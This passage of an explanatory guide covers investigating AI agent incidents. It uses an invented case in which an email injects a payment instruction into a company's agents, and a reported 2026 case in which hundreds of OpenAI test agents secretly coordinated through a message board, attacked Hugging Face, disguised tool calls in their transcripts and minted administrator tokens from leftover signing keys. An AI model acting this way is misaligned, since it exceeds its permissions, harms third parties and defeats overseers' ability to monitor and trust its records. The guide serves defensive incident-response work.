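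A company can take these steps only with its own agents, so, as Reid and colleagues point out, it can no longer act alone once its agents work with those of other organisations. If O had passed part of Ben's job to a supplier's agent, the company could refuse that agent's requests but would have to ask the supplier to stop the agent. The contract with the supplier should therefore include incident contacts and a promised response time.

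### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and around 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. With so many agents involved, there was no single job to revoke. People had previously believed that only one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

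No user had asked for the attack. The agents assigned one another work through a software store that they used as an improvised message board, and nine of 30 sampled agents had at some point received assignments that led back to one coordinating agent. A conventional delegation record would have listed separate test runs and missed these assignments, because they never passed through a system that recorded handovers. Credentials also did little to identify the agents, because many of the research workloads had shared one credential for the store before early July.

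Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an investigation that started with the actions of an unknown intruder. The company used language models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials involved. The commercial models it tried first refused the task because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The practical advice is to choose and test such a model before an incident. When Hugging Face published its findings on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the agents.

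The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The companies could match their findings only because both had kept these specific values.

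METR then had to work out which agents had done what from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to see how much was missing, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

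Some of the evidence was false, because agents had made one tool call look like another in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out that agents had altered records successfully elsewhere. There was also far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents of their own. One of these overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The broad account of joint action is well supported, but to establish exactly what one agent did, a person would need to check that agent's original transcript.

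### Restoring service

OpenAI had already contained part of this problem. On 5 July it found that someone had gained administrator control of the software store. It took the store offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Responders had dealt with the flaw they found, but agents found others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people leading the July response were not aware of the board or its significance. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect. On 27 June, staff had also traced suspicious network activity to one of the tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before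 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test found signing material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to make themselves new administrator tokens. Revoking old tokens doesn't stop someone who can sign new ones, so the company also has to replace the signing key. Finding every running copy took time. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down all work involving the affected family of models, but it found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

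For the invented company, restoring service means more than turning P back on:

- Remove the email's text from O's memory, or restore a copy from before O read it.
- Replace any credential that the agents read, and the signing key if anyone could have copied it.
- Check for lasting changes, such as a new payee, a mail-forwarding rule or a scheduled task.
- Restart O with permission to read only, and restore payments after the staged cases give the right results.

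A recorded chain lets the company limit the first three checks to the affected jobs. If the company has only ordinary logs, it has to assume that the email influenced everything O did after reading it.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the agents and to approve the restart. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company that lets agents make payments should adopt a similar default, so that an analyst working at night can disable P without first finding a manager.

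### Responsibility for an action the user did not intend

In case B, the payment falls within Ben's job, but he never asked for it. If the incident form had only one box for "responsible person", investigators would probably name him. The case file should record separately whose authority the agents used, who wrote the instruction, who decided that O could reach P during a mail summary, and who, if anyone, approved the payment.

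Surapani and colleagues treat the organisation that configures an agent as a separate principal with operational responsibility for the tools and credentials it provides. They also argue that users should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. On that view, the company is responsible for letting a stranger's email reach a payment tool, and Ben should be able to see the record and dispute it. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare similarly accepted responsibility for its choice of tools, although the attackers had got in through a supplier. Legal liability for the loss is a separate matter and depends on contracts and local rules.

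The record proves that Ana asked for the payment, but not that she knew she was bypassing a control. If O offered to pay the supplier, she may reasonably have assumed that the company allowed it.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is under Ben's delegation | The agents were working on Ben's job | Ben wanted the payment |
| An email contains the same account number | The payee may well have come from that email | The person named as the sender wrote it |
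| O's written reasoning mentions an urgent invoice | The model produced that text before it acted | The text is a full account of why it acted |
| The log has no other actions under the delegation | The company recorded no others | There were no others |
| Nobody has used an exposed key | There was no use in the systems searched | Nobody has a copy |

The sender's name may be misleading, because an attacker could have forged the address or taken over the supplier's mailbox. Accusing the supplier at this stage could harm another victim, so it is better to call them first on a number already on file.

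### Correcting the policy and closing the case

The fix should address the point where authority rose. In case A, the payment system needs to check the originating user's permission as well as P's role. In case B, a request for a mail summary should not give O the right to make payments, and a person should have to approve any new payee. Blocking the sender or adding the email's wording to a filter is worth doing, but neither would stop another attacker from writing a different message.

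The company should then replay the incident in its test copy, varying the user, the payee and the wording of the email. It should also run case C to confirm that Ben can still pay suppliers. If the company has only ordinary logs, the replay can test P's last request but not the handovers before it, so the first correction should be to start recording handovers.

The file should also include how long the company took to notice the payment, stop the job and disable the last valid token. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The company can close the case when the replay gives the right results and each job, credential and message on its list has an owner and an outcome. For some items, the company will have to record the outcome as "unknown" and set a date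 to check again whether anyone has used the exposed key.
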